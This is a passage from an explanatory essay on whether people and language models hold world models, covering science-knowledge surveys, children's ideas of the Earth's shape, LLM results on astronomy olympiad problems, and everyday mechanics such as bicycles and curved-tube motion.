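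TIME's *Does the Earth go around the sun* reported that 74% of Americans surveyed in 2012 knew that it does, compared with 66% of people in a separate survey of the European Union.

### How many people were guessing

With only two options, someone who has no idea still has an even chance of being right. If a share k of people know the answer and everyone else guesses, the share of correct answers is

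c = k + (1 − k)/2

and so k = 2c − 1. For 72% correct answers, k is 44%. If nobody guesses, k is 72%. The published result is therefore compatible with anything from 44% to 72% of adults knowing that the Earth goes around the Sun.

The lower limit should be slightly higher, because not everyone who is unsure guesses. Interviewers invite people to say that they don't know, and the National Science Board counts that as a wrong answer. In the General Social Survey's raw counts for 2018, 836 people said that the Earth goes around the Sun, 281 said the reverse, 54 didn't know and four gave no answer. If all 281 wrong answers were unlucky guesses, about 281 of the right answers should have been lucky guesses. That would leave 555 people who knew, or 47% of the sample.

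This assumes that guessers choose each answer equally often. Interviewers name the right answer first, so if guessers tend to pick the first option they hear, fewer than 47% knew. But people who have forgotten the school lesson may lean towards the wrong answer because they see the Sun cross the sky. In that case, more than 47% knew.

Someone who knows nothing has a one-in-six chance (1/2 × 1/3) of getting the question about the length of the year right, because they have to guess correctly twice. The same reasoning gives an estimate of 45% to 54% for the share of people who know both answers.

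Yet the wrong answers don't look like blind guesses. The General Social Survey's *solarrev* page shows that 159 people in 2018 said one day and only eight said one month, while people guessing blindly among the three options would have chosen each about equally often. Many of the 159 probably confused the Earth's yearly trip around the Sun with its daily turn on its axis. If so, the share who knew is close to 54%, and some of the others might have corrected themselves after a moment's thought. Alternatively, the 159 may have ruled out a month and guessed between a day and a year, in which case about 159 other people were right by luck and the share who knew falls to 40%.

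Probably fewer than a quarter of Americans believe the Sun goes around the Earth, since some of the quarter who gave that answer were guessing. Some of the nearly three quarters who answered correctly were also guessing, so that figure overstates how many people know that the Earth goes around the Sun.

### "According to astronomers"

An answer can also be wrong because the person disagrees with the scientists. In 2012, the General Social Survey split its sample to test this. Half of the people had to say whether it is true that the universe began with a huge explosion, and 39% said yes. The other half heard the same statement with "according to astronomers" in front of it, and 60% said yes. A similar phrase about the theory of evolution raised the share who agreed that human beings developed from earlier animals from 48% to 72%. These figures come from NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering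 Indicators 2014*. (NCSE, the National Center for Science Education, campaigns for the teaching of evolution.)

If adding "according to astronomers" to the question mostly helped people who knew nothing, by giving the answer away, it should have weakened the link between answering correctly and doing well on nine other science questions. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) found that the link became stronger. People who got the reworded question right scored about 1.7 points higher on those nine questions than people who got it wrong, compared with a difference of 1.3 points for the original wording. About a fifth of Americans therefore seem to know what astronomers think about the Big Bang without believing it themselves.

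An astronomer could also object to the statement, because the Big Bang was an expansion of space, not an explosion within it. In 2018, only about half of people with a graduate degree called the statement true.

The wording also matters for comparisons between countries. NCSE reports that 68% of Canadians accepted the Big Bang statement in 2013 and 67% of South Koreans did in 2004, compared with 38% of Americans in 2018. Adding three words to the statement closed most of this gap, so much of it may not reflect a difference in knowledge. The National Science Board has left the Big Bang and evolution statements out of its knowledge score since 2010 because they may measure belief. This should be much less of a problem for the question about the Earth and the Sun, since few people reject the Earth's motion on principle.

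### Other subjects

The most recent large European survey didn't repeat the question about the Earth and the Sun, but four of its statements match American ones. For Eurobarometer's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025), interviewers questioned 34,207 people in 35 countries in September and October 2024. The European figures here are for the 27 members of the European Union:

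| Share who answered correctly | United States, 2018 | European Union, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The continents have been moving for millions of years (true) | 79% | 84% |
| Human beings developed from earlier species of animals (true) | 49% | 67% |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria (false) | 50% | 53% |
| Lasers work by focusing sound waves (false) | 44% | 45% |

The guessing formula fails on the last row, where 45% correct answers give −10% as the share who know. If everyone had guessed, about half would have been right, so a fair number of people must have said that they didn't know or believed that lasers use sound. Among Americans without a high school diploma, only 16% were right about antibiotics, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The wrong answers in these surveys include guesses, admitted ignorance and firm false beliefs, and the published percentages don't separate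 them.

Wrong answers about antibiotics and lasers were 7 to 10 percentage points more common in Europe in 2024 than in 2021, but this may not be a real decline in knowledge. Some countries used online questionnaires during the pandemic, and people who fill in a form at home can look up the answers. The interviewing method changed completely between the two surveys in 11 countries and partly in another six, so Eurobarometer advises caution about the comparison.

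### Explaining the seasons

Someone can know that the Earth takes a year to go around the Sun and still have little idea of what follows from it. The seasons are the standard example. The Earth's axis leans by about 23 degrees and points in the same direction all year. In June the northern half leans towards the Sun, so it has longer days and the Sun climbs higher in the sky. The same happens in the southern half in December.

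In the film *A Private Universe* (1987), Matthew Schneps and Philip Sadler asked people at a Harvard graduation ceremony to explain the seasons or the phases of the Moon. Several graduates confidently said that summer comes when the Earth is closer to the Sun. By the usual count, 21 of 23 people gave a wrong explanation, but so few short interviews can't show how common such mistakes are. *Design and validation of an instrument to test students' understanding* (2020) cites better evidence from many later studies, which found the same ideas in students of different ages and levels. Some students also think that the tilt of the Earth's axis changes during the year, and many don't know that the place where the Sun sets moves with the seasons.

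Distance from the Sun can't explain the seasons, because Australia has summer while Europe has winter, though both are about equally far from the Sun. Many people who give the distance explanation know that Australia's seasons are reversed. In *An astronomical survey conducted in Belgium* (2013), about 70% of students and 80% of the public correctly compared Belgium's seasons with those in the United States or Australia. But well over half of those who were right about the other countries still gave the wrong answer about the Sun's distance. Even among people who said that the Earth's distance from the Sun doesn't change, half gave the Earth's closeness to the Sun in summer as a cause of the heat.

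Those last two answers can't both be true, so these people were not answering from a single consistent picture. But the format of the Belgian survey may have encouraged the contradiction. It listed possible causes and asked people to mark each one true or false, and someone who has never thought about the matter may agree with any that sound plausible.

Open questions avoid this problem. Gangui, Iglesias and Quinteros (2010), in *Indagación llevada a cabo con docentes de primaria en formación*, gave a written questionnaire to 81 trainee primary school teachers in Argentina. *Some remarks on a current study involving preservice elementary teachers* (2010) reports how they explained the seasons. Thirty-three of them, or 41%, used the distance from the Sun. One named the tilt of the axis, and three combined the tilt with the Earth's movement around the Sun. Asked later why summer is hotter than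 winter in the southern hemisphere, 36% again used distance. (The Earth really is closest to the Sun in January, when Argentina has summer, so their explanation at least gives the right season for Argentina. It would give Europe summer in January as well.)

About a tenth of the trainees said that the climate causes the seasons, which reverses cause and effect. When Gangui and colleagues asked a first group of 16 whether people in the southern hemisphere live upside down, all of them said no, which would be marked correct on a true-or-false survey, but none could explain why, even briefly.

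Researchers in physics and astronomy education write multiple-choice tests that are harder to pass in this way. *Resource Letter RBAI-1* (Madsen, McKagan and Sayre, 2016) describes the usual method. Researchers first interview students about a topic, then base the wrong options on the students' most common mistakes, in the students' own words. They try the questions on more students and on experts, revise them, and check the results statistically across many courses. A student who thinks summer is when the Earth is closest to the Sun will find that answer among the options.

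The best-known test of this kind is the Force Concept Inventory, which covers basic physics. According to Madsen and colleagues, instructors often think it is trivial until they see how badly their own students do. It was the first such test to show that traditional teaching doesn't help students learn the most basic ideas of Newton's physics.

An easy question and a harder one about the same subject can give very different impressions of what people know. According to Pew Research Center's *What the Public Knows and Does Not Know About Science* (2015), 76% of American adults know that the Moon's gravity causes the tides, but only 5% know that the Sun's gravity and the Earth's rotation also affect them.

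### Language models on astronomy problems

Current language models answer the survey questions easily, but this is weak evidence of a world model because the answers appear repeatedly in their training text. Problems from astronomy competitions are a better test, since most require a calculation or derivation.

*Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad* (Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 49 theory problems and eight data analysis problems from the 2022 to 2025 rounds of the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics, a competition for secondary school students. Two graders with long experience of the olympiad marked every answer by the official rules. Each model had one attempt and got the same sheet of constants as the students. The researchers left out the observing round, in which students work with telescopes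 and the real sky.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86% on the theory problems and GPT-5 scored 84%. The median student scored between 20% and 39%, depending on the year. Both models would have placed first or second among the 200 to 300 students in all four years. Memorized solutions can't explain these scores, because the models did about as well on the 2025 exam, held after the companies had collected the training data, as on the earlier exams. On data analysis, which involves reading and drawing graphs, GPT-5 scored 89% and the other models scored between 48% and 76%.

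The difference between facts and reasoning appears in models too. OpenAI's o3 and the two Claude models score similarly well on AstroMLab, a set of multiple-choice astronomy questions. But on the olympiad's theory problems, o3 scored 78% and the Claude models scored 65% and 61%.

Pinheiro and colleagues also sorted the theory problems by whether they require spatial reasoning, for example about the positions of stars on the celestial sphere, the imaginary globe around the Earth:

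| Average theory score, 2022–2025 | Physics and mathematics | Geometry and space |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 76% |
| o3 | 89% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 52% |

GPT-5 sometimes wrote equations that broke basic rules of geometry on a sphere. Models also misidentified angles between positions in the sky, even when the problem described the geometry clearly in words, so misreading pictures doesn't fully explain the errors. Unlike students, who can draw a sketch, these models could reason only in text. They did much better on the spatial problems from 2022, but there were only four, and the one long problem was based on a study published in 1981.

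This geometry is hard for people too, so the gap would be more informative if it were compared with the students' own scores on the two kinds of problem. *Design and validation of an instrument* cites research in which spatial reasoning was a key factor in whether students could explain the seasons, eclipses and the phases of the Moon. To understand the seasons, a student has to connect the view from the ground with the Earth's motion as seen from space. GPT-3 failed at a similar change of viewpoint when it described an eclipse as seen from the Moon. Even the weakest model's average on the spatial problems was higher than the median student's total in any of the four years, so any spatial weakness in these models is relative to their own performance on physics.

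One mistake all five models made was confusing the tropical year with the sidereal year. The tropical year runs from one spring equinox to the next. The sidereal year, the time the Earth takes to return to the same position relative to the stars, is about 20 minutes longer. Some of the models' solutions also treated the tropical year as identical to the calendar year. Anyone who confused these years would still have answered correctly on the American survey, where the only alternatives to a year were a day and a month.

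The 2025 models are no longer the best available. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested some newer ones on 300 questions from the US astronomy olympiad. GPT-5.5 earned 71% of the credit on text-only questions, 59% on questions with images and 67% overall. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is worse at astronomy than GPT-5, because the questions and marking were different, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 no extra time to reason, and the prompt asked for a concise answer. A GPT-5 model did the marking, although a Claude model gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score on the text questions. Lama and colleagues warn that the questions with images may be harder for reasons unrelated to the images.

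Much smaller models did badly. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, scored 12% on the text questions, and AstroSage 8B, a model of the same size with special training in astronomy, scored 10%. A model like Llama 3 can easily answer correctly when an interviewer asks whether the Earth goes around the Sun and how long it takes, but like the trainee teachers, it may still be unable to do much with those facts.

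## The shape of the Earth: do children have a model or fragments?

Young children, like the trainee teachers, can know a fact about astronomy without knowing what follows from it. Many six-year-olds say the Earth is round and also that it has an edge. Psychologists have argued for more than 30 years about what such answers reveal. Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer think most of these children have a coherent but wrong model of the Earth. Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki, Michael Siegal and others think the children have picked up only scattered facts, and that the strangest answers come from the way researchers question them.

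The dispute over GPT-3, like the one over children, was about whether wrong answers come from an inaccurate model or from having no model. But researchers cannot edit a child's idea of the Earth to see which answers change, so all the evidence about children is behavioural.

### Mental models and knowledge in pieces

Psychologists mostly associate the term "mental model" with Philip Johnson-Laird. In a 1983 book, he argued that people reason by building a small copy of a situation in their minds and inspecting it, not by applying rules of logic. Someone who hears that the bakery is north of the bank and the bank is north of the school can arrange the three in her mind and see that the bakery is north of the school.

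In *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1994) say that a mental model must have a structure like that of the thing it represents, and that a person must be able to run it to predict and explain what happens. They add that people usually build these models on the spot to solve a particular problem, using more lasting assumptions. A child could therefore have a mental model in their sense without the stable representation that Marcus requires.

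Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, proposed the main alternative, "knowledge in pieces", in 1988. In his view, untrained people understand the physical world through many fragments, and different situations bring different ones to mind. This resembles the bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT, except that the network's rules usually combined into a correct board, while a child's fragments may never fit together.

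### Sixty interviews

Vosniadou and Brewer interviewed 60 American schoolchildren for *Mental models of the earth* (1992). Vosniadou describes the project's questions in *Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy* (1989). Factual questions, such as "What is the shape of the earth?", test what children have heard. Generative questions make them work something out, such as whether they would ever reach the end of the Earth if they walked for many days.

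All but one of the first-graders said the Earth was round or a circle, and drew a circle. But 60% of the six-year-olds and 20% of the eight-year-olds said it had an edge.

Vosniadou and Brewer listed the answers they would expect from a child with each possible model, then looked for the model that best fit each child's answers. Jeremy Dean, in *How Children Learn the Earth Isn’t Flat*, gives the counts:

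| Model | What the child seems to believe | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | People live all around the outside of a ball | 23 |
| Hollow sphere | People live on flat ground inside a ball | 12 |
| Dual Earth | People live on a flat Earth, and a round one is up in the sky | 8 |
| Flattened sphere | The ball is flat at the top and bottom, where people live | 4 |
| Disc or rectangle | The Earth is flat and has an edge | 2 |
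| Mixed | No consistent model | 11 |

Vosniadou and Brewer explain the wrong models by two assumptions that children make from everyday experience, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. A child who hears that the Earth is a ball has to reconcile this with both. In the dual Earth model, children keep both assumptions by adding a second Earth. In the hollow sphere model, the Earth no longer needs support, but people still stand on flat ground.

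Vosniadou argued in 1989 that children can't have learned these ideas from adults, so they must have constructed them to reconcile the idea of a round Earth with their belief that it is flat. This is a good argument against simple copying, but children could also produce ideas no adult taught them by making up answers to satisfy an interviewer.

The interviews gave children a reason to make something up. Vosniadou reports that children gave many of the strange models when interviewers asked why they had made a round Earth when we live on a flat one. An adult had just told the child that the Earth is flat, so describing a second Earth in the sky was a reasonable way to agree with the adult.

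The word "earth" can also mean the ground. The anthropologist Tim Ingold discusses a girl called Darcy, who said that the Earth was round but accepted that it wasn't round if the interviewer meant the ground. He thinks she was perfectly consistent in her own terms. Darcy's answers fit the dual Earth model, but an adult who knows that the Earth is a planet could say the same things.

Other answers are harder to blame on the wording. When the researchers showed the six-year-olds a picture of a man standing at the bottom of the Earth, 30% said he would fall off, and 75% said a ball he dropped would fall away from the Earth. These children evidently had a strong sense that things fall downwards. But at least 45% of the six-year-olds must have thought that the ball would fall off and the man wouldn't, so they weren't applying one idea of gravity to both.

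### How often chance produces a model

Vosniadou and Brewer adjusted the expected answers for some models after seeing what the children said. They also allowed each child one "acceptable deviation", an answer that didn't fit the model but could plausibly be explained. In *Children’s understanding of the earth in a multicultural community*, Nobes, Moore and colleagues (2003) object that this is circular, because researchers can find consistency by excusing the inconsistencies. They also point out that some questions overlapped. For example, a child who says that the Earth has no edge is unlikely to say that you can fall off it.

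Excusing even one mismatched answer can make many more children seem to have a model by chance. Suppose that children answer seven yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and that researchers look for five particular patterns. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of answers, so about 4% of the children will match one of the patterns exactly. If the researchers excuse any one mismatch, each pattern covers eight sets of answers, and up to 31% of the children will seem to have a model. Vosniadou and Brewer were stricter than this, since they excused only certain answers, but a count of coherent children still means little without an estimate of what chance would produce.

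Nobes and colleagues interviewed 167 children aged four to eight at schools in East London. About half came from Gujarati families, many of which had relatives in India, and the rest were white. The researchers had expected that family ties abroad might help children learn about the Earth, but the two groups did about equally well after adjustment for English vocabulary.

Each child chose between plastic models of a ball, a ball with a flat top and a disc. The child then had to say whether someone who walked for many days would fall off the edge of the world, whether people can live all over it, and whether the sky is all around it or only on top. The answers could be combined in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways.

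If a child's answers have nothing to do with each other, the chance of any combination is the product of the chances of its parts. The proportions of children who answered the four questions correctly were 85%, 67%, 71% and 53%, so the expected share who got everything right is

0.85 × 0.67 × 0.71 × 0.53 ≈ 0.21

Of the 162 children with a full set of answers, 58 (36%) gave a combination that matched one of Vosniadou and Brewer's models. By chance, 31% would have matched, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of these 58 children, 44 had answered everything correctly. Only one child gave all the answers expected from someone who believes in a flat Earth, and nobody used the ball and the disc together to show two Earths.

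This is strong evidence against the claim that more than 80% of children answer from a few coherent models, at least with these questions. But there was also little sign of the correct model. About 35 children would have got everything right by chance, not far below the actual 44. Yet Nobes and colleagues accept that children eventually acquire a coherent model of a round Earth. Either many of the correct answers came from fragments too, or four questions were too few to detect a model. The study therefore can't rule out that a few children believed in a hollow or flat Earth.

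*Astronomers' representations of the earth and day / night cycle* (Nobes, Frède and Panagiotaki, 2022) reviews a more direct check from 2011, in which Valérie Frède and colleagues repeated Vosniadou and Brewer's drawing task and open questions. With the original scoring, they got similar results, but a statistical analysis of the same answers found no evidence of the strange models. The search for a law of gravity in the orbit experiments had the same kind of weakness, because it returned a formula even when no simple formula fit the predictions.

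### Adults and astronomers take the test

Panagiotaki, Nobes and Banerjee (2006), in *Is the world round or flat*, gave 59 children aged six to eight and 33 adults multiple-choice questions and a choice of three-dimensional models. They included a full range of possible answers because critics had complained that earlier tests offered too few. Only 10% of the children showed any sign of a coherent but wrong model of the Earth, and the others who gave wrong answers were inconsistent.

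If the original questions produced the strange models, they might also confuse adults. Nobes and Panagiotaki tested this in *Mental models or methodological artefacts* (2009) by giving 484 adults either the original test or a version with clearer wording. Many who took the original gave the same "naive" drawings and answers as children, but far fewer did with the clearer version. Some adults are confused about astronomy, as the public surveys show, so ignorance could explain part of this result.

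Nobes and colleagues therefore gave the original questions, translated into French, to 44 people whose knowledge nobody would doubt: 27 professional astronomers and 17 postgraduate and postdoctoral researchers at the Paris and Toulouse observatories. They told the participants that the questionnaire was for children and might seem very easy.

Only 58% of the astronomers' answers about the Earth counted as scientific. When asked where people live, 29 chose "only on the top of the earth" and 17 chose "all around the earth", with some choosing both. Twenty-one said the Earth has an end or edge, and 25 said it doesn't. Seventeen said there is ground below the Earth, and 16 said there is sky or space.

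Their drawings were better. Of the 44 astronomers, 39 made drawings of the Earth that counted as scientific, usually a circle with people around it. Two drew nothing. The other three made drawings that could pass for a flat Earth. Two of these showed only the top of the planet with the sky above it, and one put the sky and clouds inside the circle.

The astronomers' comments explain many of these answers. "Below the earth" could mean under the surface or on the far side of the planet, and nine astronomers said the phrase made no sense. One noted that the Earth has an end in the sense that its volume is finite. Another pointed out that someone who walks for a few days doesn't get very far. The most critical astronomer said the questions showed a very limited knowledge of astronomy and warned that they would lead to completely wrong conclusions about children.

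Thirty-six astronomers also lost marks for saying that the Sun moves, which is true because it travels around the galaxy. The scoring required them to say that it doesn't. When they had to change a drawing from day to night, 33 moved the Sun, although 43 said that the Earth had rotated. Drawing the Sun in a new place is much easier than drawing a rotating Earth.

Nobes and colleagues then sorted the astronomers into models by Vosniadou and Brewer's method, leaving out the two who hadn't drawn anything. Using the most scientific answer whenever an astronomer had given several to a question, they classified only 18 of the 42 as having a scientific model, and 13 of those qualified only because an acceptable deviation was allowed. Using the least scientific answers reduced the number to 11. All the others counted as mixed.

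The researchers also compared the astronomers with two groups of six- and seven-year-olds from an earlier study. One group had answered the original questions. The other had answered clearer ones, which asked them, for example, to imagine looking at the Earth from a spaceship:

| Share whose answer counted as scientific | Astronomers, original questions | Children, original questions | Children, clearer questions |
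|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of the Earth | 89% | 69% | 91% |
| The Earth is round like a ball | 43% | 31% | 91% |
| A long straight walk leads back to the start | 80% | 45% | 67% |
| Sky or space is below the Earth | 36% | 48% | 76% |
| Average score out of 4 | 2.48 | 1.93 | 3.25 |

The children who were asked the clearer questions outscored the astronomers, partly because of the scoring. Twenty-four astronomers described the Earth as "oval like a flattened ball", which the comparison counted as wrong, although the Earth bulges slightly at the equator. Counting it as correct would raise the astronomers' average to about 3. The confusing question about what is below the Earth more than accounts for the rest of the gap.

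Of the children asked the original questions, 62% called the Earth a disc or a circle, compared with 5% of those asked clearer questions, who imagined themselves in a spaceship. Vosniadou herself had warned in 1989 that a child who says "circle" may mean a ball. But a quarter of the children asked the clearer questions still said that a long walk would end at the edge of the Earth, so ambiguous wording doesn't explain all the wrong answers.

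The astronomers' results support only part of the case against Vosniadou and Brewer. None of the astronomers gave answers that fit a flat, hollow or dual Earth. The test made people with a coherent model look incoherent, whereas Vosniadou and Brewer had found that most children looked coherent. The evidence that children with scattered knowledge can give answers that fit a hollow Earth comes mainly from the statistical studies. Nobes and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the astronomers' difficulties were specific to experts. For example, a six-year-old who says that the Sun moves is probably not thinking of its motion through the galaxy.

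### Vosniadou's replies

Vosniadou's main replies came before the studies of adults and astronomers. In *Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy* (2004), 72 children in Athens answered either open or multiple-choice questions. The open questions again produced mostly coherent models, but the multiple-choice questions gave different results. The paper concludes that the two methods draw on different kinds of knowledge.

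This criticism of multiple-choice tests is fair, since a child may pick out a ball because she has seen a globe, without being able to work out what would happen on a long walk. GPT-3 likewise got an open question about grape juice wrong, then chose the right answer when given two options. But repeating the result with the same kind of interview doesn't answer the objection that the interview and its scoring produce the models attributed to children.

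Vosniadou, Skopeliti and Ikospentaki made a stronger reply in *Reconsidering the role of artifacts in reasoning* (2005). Forty-four children first drew the Earth and made it out of play-dough, and later answered questions with a globe present. Many then based some answers on the globe and others on their earlier ideas, apparently without noticing. The researchers argue that without a globe, children can distort the idea of a round Earth to fit what they already believe, and that a globe prevents this, which makes their answers inconsistent.

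If this is right, the plastic models in the London study may have disrupted ideas that were coherent before the interview. However, Frède and colleagues found no statistical evidence of the strange mental models even when children made their own drawings. In another study cited by Nobes and colleagues, children drew the Earth and chose a plastic model about two weeks apart. Most children's drawings had little or no connection with the models they chose, and many who had drawn a strange Earth chose the ball.

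Drawings can't be the whole explanation either. In a 1996 study in India, Ala Samarapungavan, Vosniadou and Brewer used clay and ready-made models and still found discs and hollow spheres, but no dual Earths. Some of the children seemed to think the Earth was a dish floating on water, an idea that Nobes and colleagues trace to local mythology.

More recently, Kyriakopoulou and Vosniadou (2020) cited research suggesting that scientific ideas coexist with people's earlier ones instead of replacing them. This narrows the disagreement between the two sides, because someone who switches between two ideas of the Earth isn't answering every question from a single model. The astronomers also switched, answering some questions as if they were standing on the ground and others as if they were looking from space. But an astronomer knows how the two views fit together and could explain it if asked.

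On the present evidence, most children who give contradictory answers probably have fragments of knowledge, and Vosniadou and Brewer's scoring made their knowledge look more coherent than it was. But Nobes and colleagues go too far when they conclude that children's intuitions about flatness and support are very weak or don't exist. The children who thought the ball would fall off the Earth seem to have had a strong intuition, even if they didn't apply it to the man.

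Researchers could check a test for language models by giving it to people who certainly have the relevant world model, just as astronomers answered the children's questions. If failing the test is supposed to show that a system lacks a world model, these people should be able to pass it under the same conditions. The oracle in the orbit experiments served a similar purpose, but it received the true state in a convenient form, while the astronomers had to interpret the same ambiguous questions as the children.

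## Bicycles and moving objects: what people know of everyday mechanics

People often understand familiar machines and moving objects little better than they understand astronomy, even though they can see for themselves how a bicycle is put together. Children have to learn the shape of the Earth from other people and can easily misunderstand what they are told, but the mistakes about everyday objects suggest that relying on others is not the only source of people's odd ideas about astronomy.

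### Where the chain goes

In a 2006 study, Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, asked people to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to an unfinished sketch of a bicycle. She then asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures. Lawson counted only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle. The most common was running the chain around both wheels, because the chain would then have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

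| Share who made at least one serious error | Drawing | Choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts, told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 58 non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 16% | 12% |
| 68 cycling experts, mostly weekly riders | 9% | 13% |

About half of the 175 people in the first two rows made a serious mistake on the picture test, so poor drawing wasn't the main problem. Most of them rarely or never cycled, though almost all had learned to ride. Someone guessing would choose all three correct pictures only once in 64 tries, so most of the people who got them all right must have known something about bicycles.

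The hint in the second row didn't help. The group given the hint did worse mainly because it included more women, and among non-experts, women made about three times as many errors as men. Cycling experience can't fully explain this difference, since the non-expert men did about as well as the expert women, who cycled much more.

Riding a bicycle seems to teach people little about its parts. Thirty of the 175 non-experts rode at least once a month, and they did about as well as the rest. One woman who cycled most days drew both the frame and the chain incorrectly. People who had a bicycle in view, however, did about as well as the experts. This suggests that many people don't remember the layout because they can look at a bicycle when they need to know, much as a chess player can look at the board.

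### An illusion of understanding

Many of Lawson's participants were surprised by how little they knew. Four years earlier, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had named this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

1. People learn to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (deep understanding).
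2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as zips and can openers.
3. They write a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work and rate their understanding again.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and give a final rating.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49 for two of the original studies, a drop of about half a standard deviation in the average rating. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the result.

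Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, discusses whether regression to the mean could explain the fall in people's average ratings. It could do this only if the researchers chose things that people had rated too highly. Someone who gives an unusually high rating by accident will probably give a lower one next time, but someone who gives an unusually low rating will probably give a higher one, so the two effects would otherwise tend to cancel out.

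The illusion is about what people think they know, so we can't tell from a fall from 5 to 4 on the scale whether their explanation of a zip was right. Lawson tested the knowledge itself. In her first two experiments, people's ratings of their own understanding fell by only 0.1 and 0.2 points after the test, and neither fall was statistically significant. Many people who had drawn an unusable bicycle apparently still thought they understood bicycles fairly well.

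### A ball leaving a curved tube

A ball rolling through a curved tube turns because the wall keeps pushing it towards the inside of the curve. For a ball of mass m moving at speed v around a curve of radius r, the push is F = mv²/r. At the end of the tube, the push stops, and the ball continues in a straight line.

In 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green asked 47 students to draw the path, seen from above, of a ball leaving a curved tube or released from a string while whirling. Thirty-two had taken physics at school or university. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33% drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube and 51% for a ball leaving a spiral one. For the ball on a string, 30% thought it would keep curving after its release. Some students explained that the tube or string gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would gradually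 run out. This resembles a medieval theory in which a moving object carries a force, called impetus, that keeps it going until the force fades.

These errors may now be less common. Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, gave slightly modified versions of this and two similar problems to students in introductory physics courses at six American universities. The 214 students who answered the tube question drew curved paths less often than those in 1980. On a question about a swinging pendulum, 14.5% drew a horizontal force on the ball, in either direction. An earlier study had found horizontal forces in 63% of drawings, though it counted only those in the direction of motion.

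But the students in 2022 had just studied forces, in courses designed using earlier research on students' mistakes. The results also varied widely between courses, from 4.5% to 36.8% on the pendulum question. And in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, Jennings and Davies (2017) found that 15 of 24 Canadian undergraduates (62.5%) drew the wrong path for the spiral. Adults clearly do make this error, but it isn't a fixed feature of how they think.

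### Fragments or a simulation

McCloskey thought that people had a coherent but wrong theory of motion, much as Vosniadou and Brewer thought that children had coherent but wrong models of the Earth. DiSessa instead attributed such errors to separate small intuitions, which he called "knowledge in pieces". Examples are that effects die away and that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger. The intuition about closeness is right for a campfire but gives the wrong answer about the seasons. A spiral tube might make someone think that things keep doing what they were doing, even if that person has no theory of impetus.

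People's different predictions about water and a ball are good evidence for this view. According to Jennings and Davies, people correctly predict that water will leave a coiled hose in a straight line, but wrongly predict that a ball will follow a curved path when it leaves a tube of the same shape. Someone with one general theory of motion, right or wrong, should give the same answer in both cases.

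In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people often do have a general model, which works roughly like the software that moves objects in a video game. On this account, a person judges whether a tower of blocks will fall by forming an approximate picture of where the blocks are and imagining what happens next, moment by moment. Repeating this with slightly different positions gives a rough probability. If the tower falls in eight out of ten imagined runs, the person concludes that it will probably fall. The proposal also explains some mistakes. A carefully balanced tower looks as if it should collapse, because it would if the blocks were even slightly out of place.

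On the scale that Mitchell borrowed from Andreas, this would be a simulator. Its defenders argue that people make errors like the curved path mainly when they reason from a sketch, and make far fewer when they see realistic motion. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) found in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories* that adults were better at picking out the ball's correct path when they saw it move. But Jennings and Davies describe a 1983 experiment in which showing people moving displays before they answered made no significant difference.

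In 2020, Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues, including Ernest Davis, reported a more serious problem for the simulation account. They showed people videos of colliding objects and asked how likely various events were. People tended to rate two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone, which is the same error as in the question about Linda the bank teller.

Counting the results of simulations can't produce this error. If a ball hits a block in six runs out of ten, it can't hit the block and knock it over in seven. Ilona Bass and colleagues answered in 2021 that people may simulate only some of the objects in a scene to save effort. A question that mentions a second object could lead them to include it and so imagine a different course of events. That could explain the error, but it makes the simulation account harder to test, because a researcher needs to know which objects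 a person left out.

Both accounts can be partly right. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* suggests that people's intuitions vary more with the kind of task than with the physical principle involved. A person might mentally simulate a falling tower but use a rule of thumb for a diagram of a tube. If so, a mistake on the diagram is little evidence about whether she can simulate physical events.

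### Riding and catching

People who can't show where a bicycle chain goes can still ride a bicycle. They lean into turns, brake in time and correct a wobble before they fall. A questionnaire doesn't measure these abilities, so a researcher who relied only on one might conclude that these people had no working knowledge of bicycles. This is one of the strongest points in favour of the argument from human error.

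Jennings and Davies compared words and action more directly. They built a large spiral tube and divided students into three groups. One group drew the ball's path on paper, another looked at the real tube and chose among six drawn paths, and the third reached to catch a real ball as it emerged. The students who reached for the ball were by far the most accurate, and those who chose a drawn path did worst. The number of physics courses the students had taken made no significant difference.

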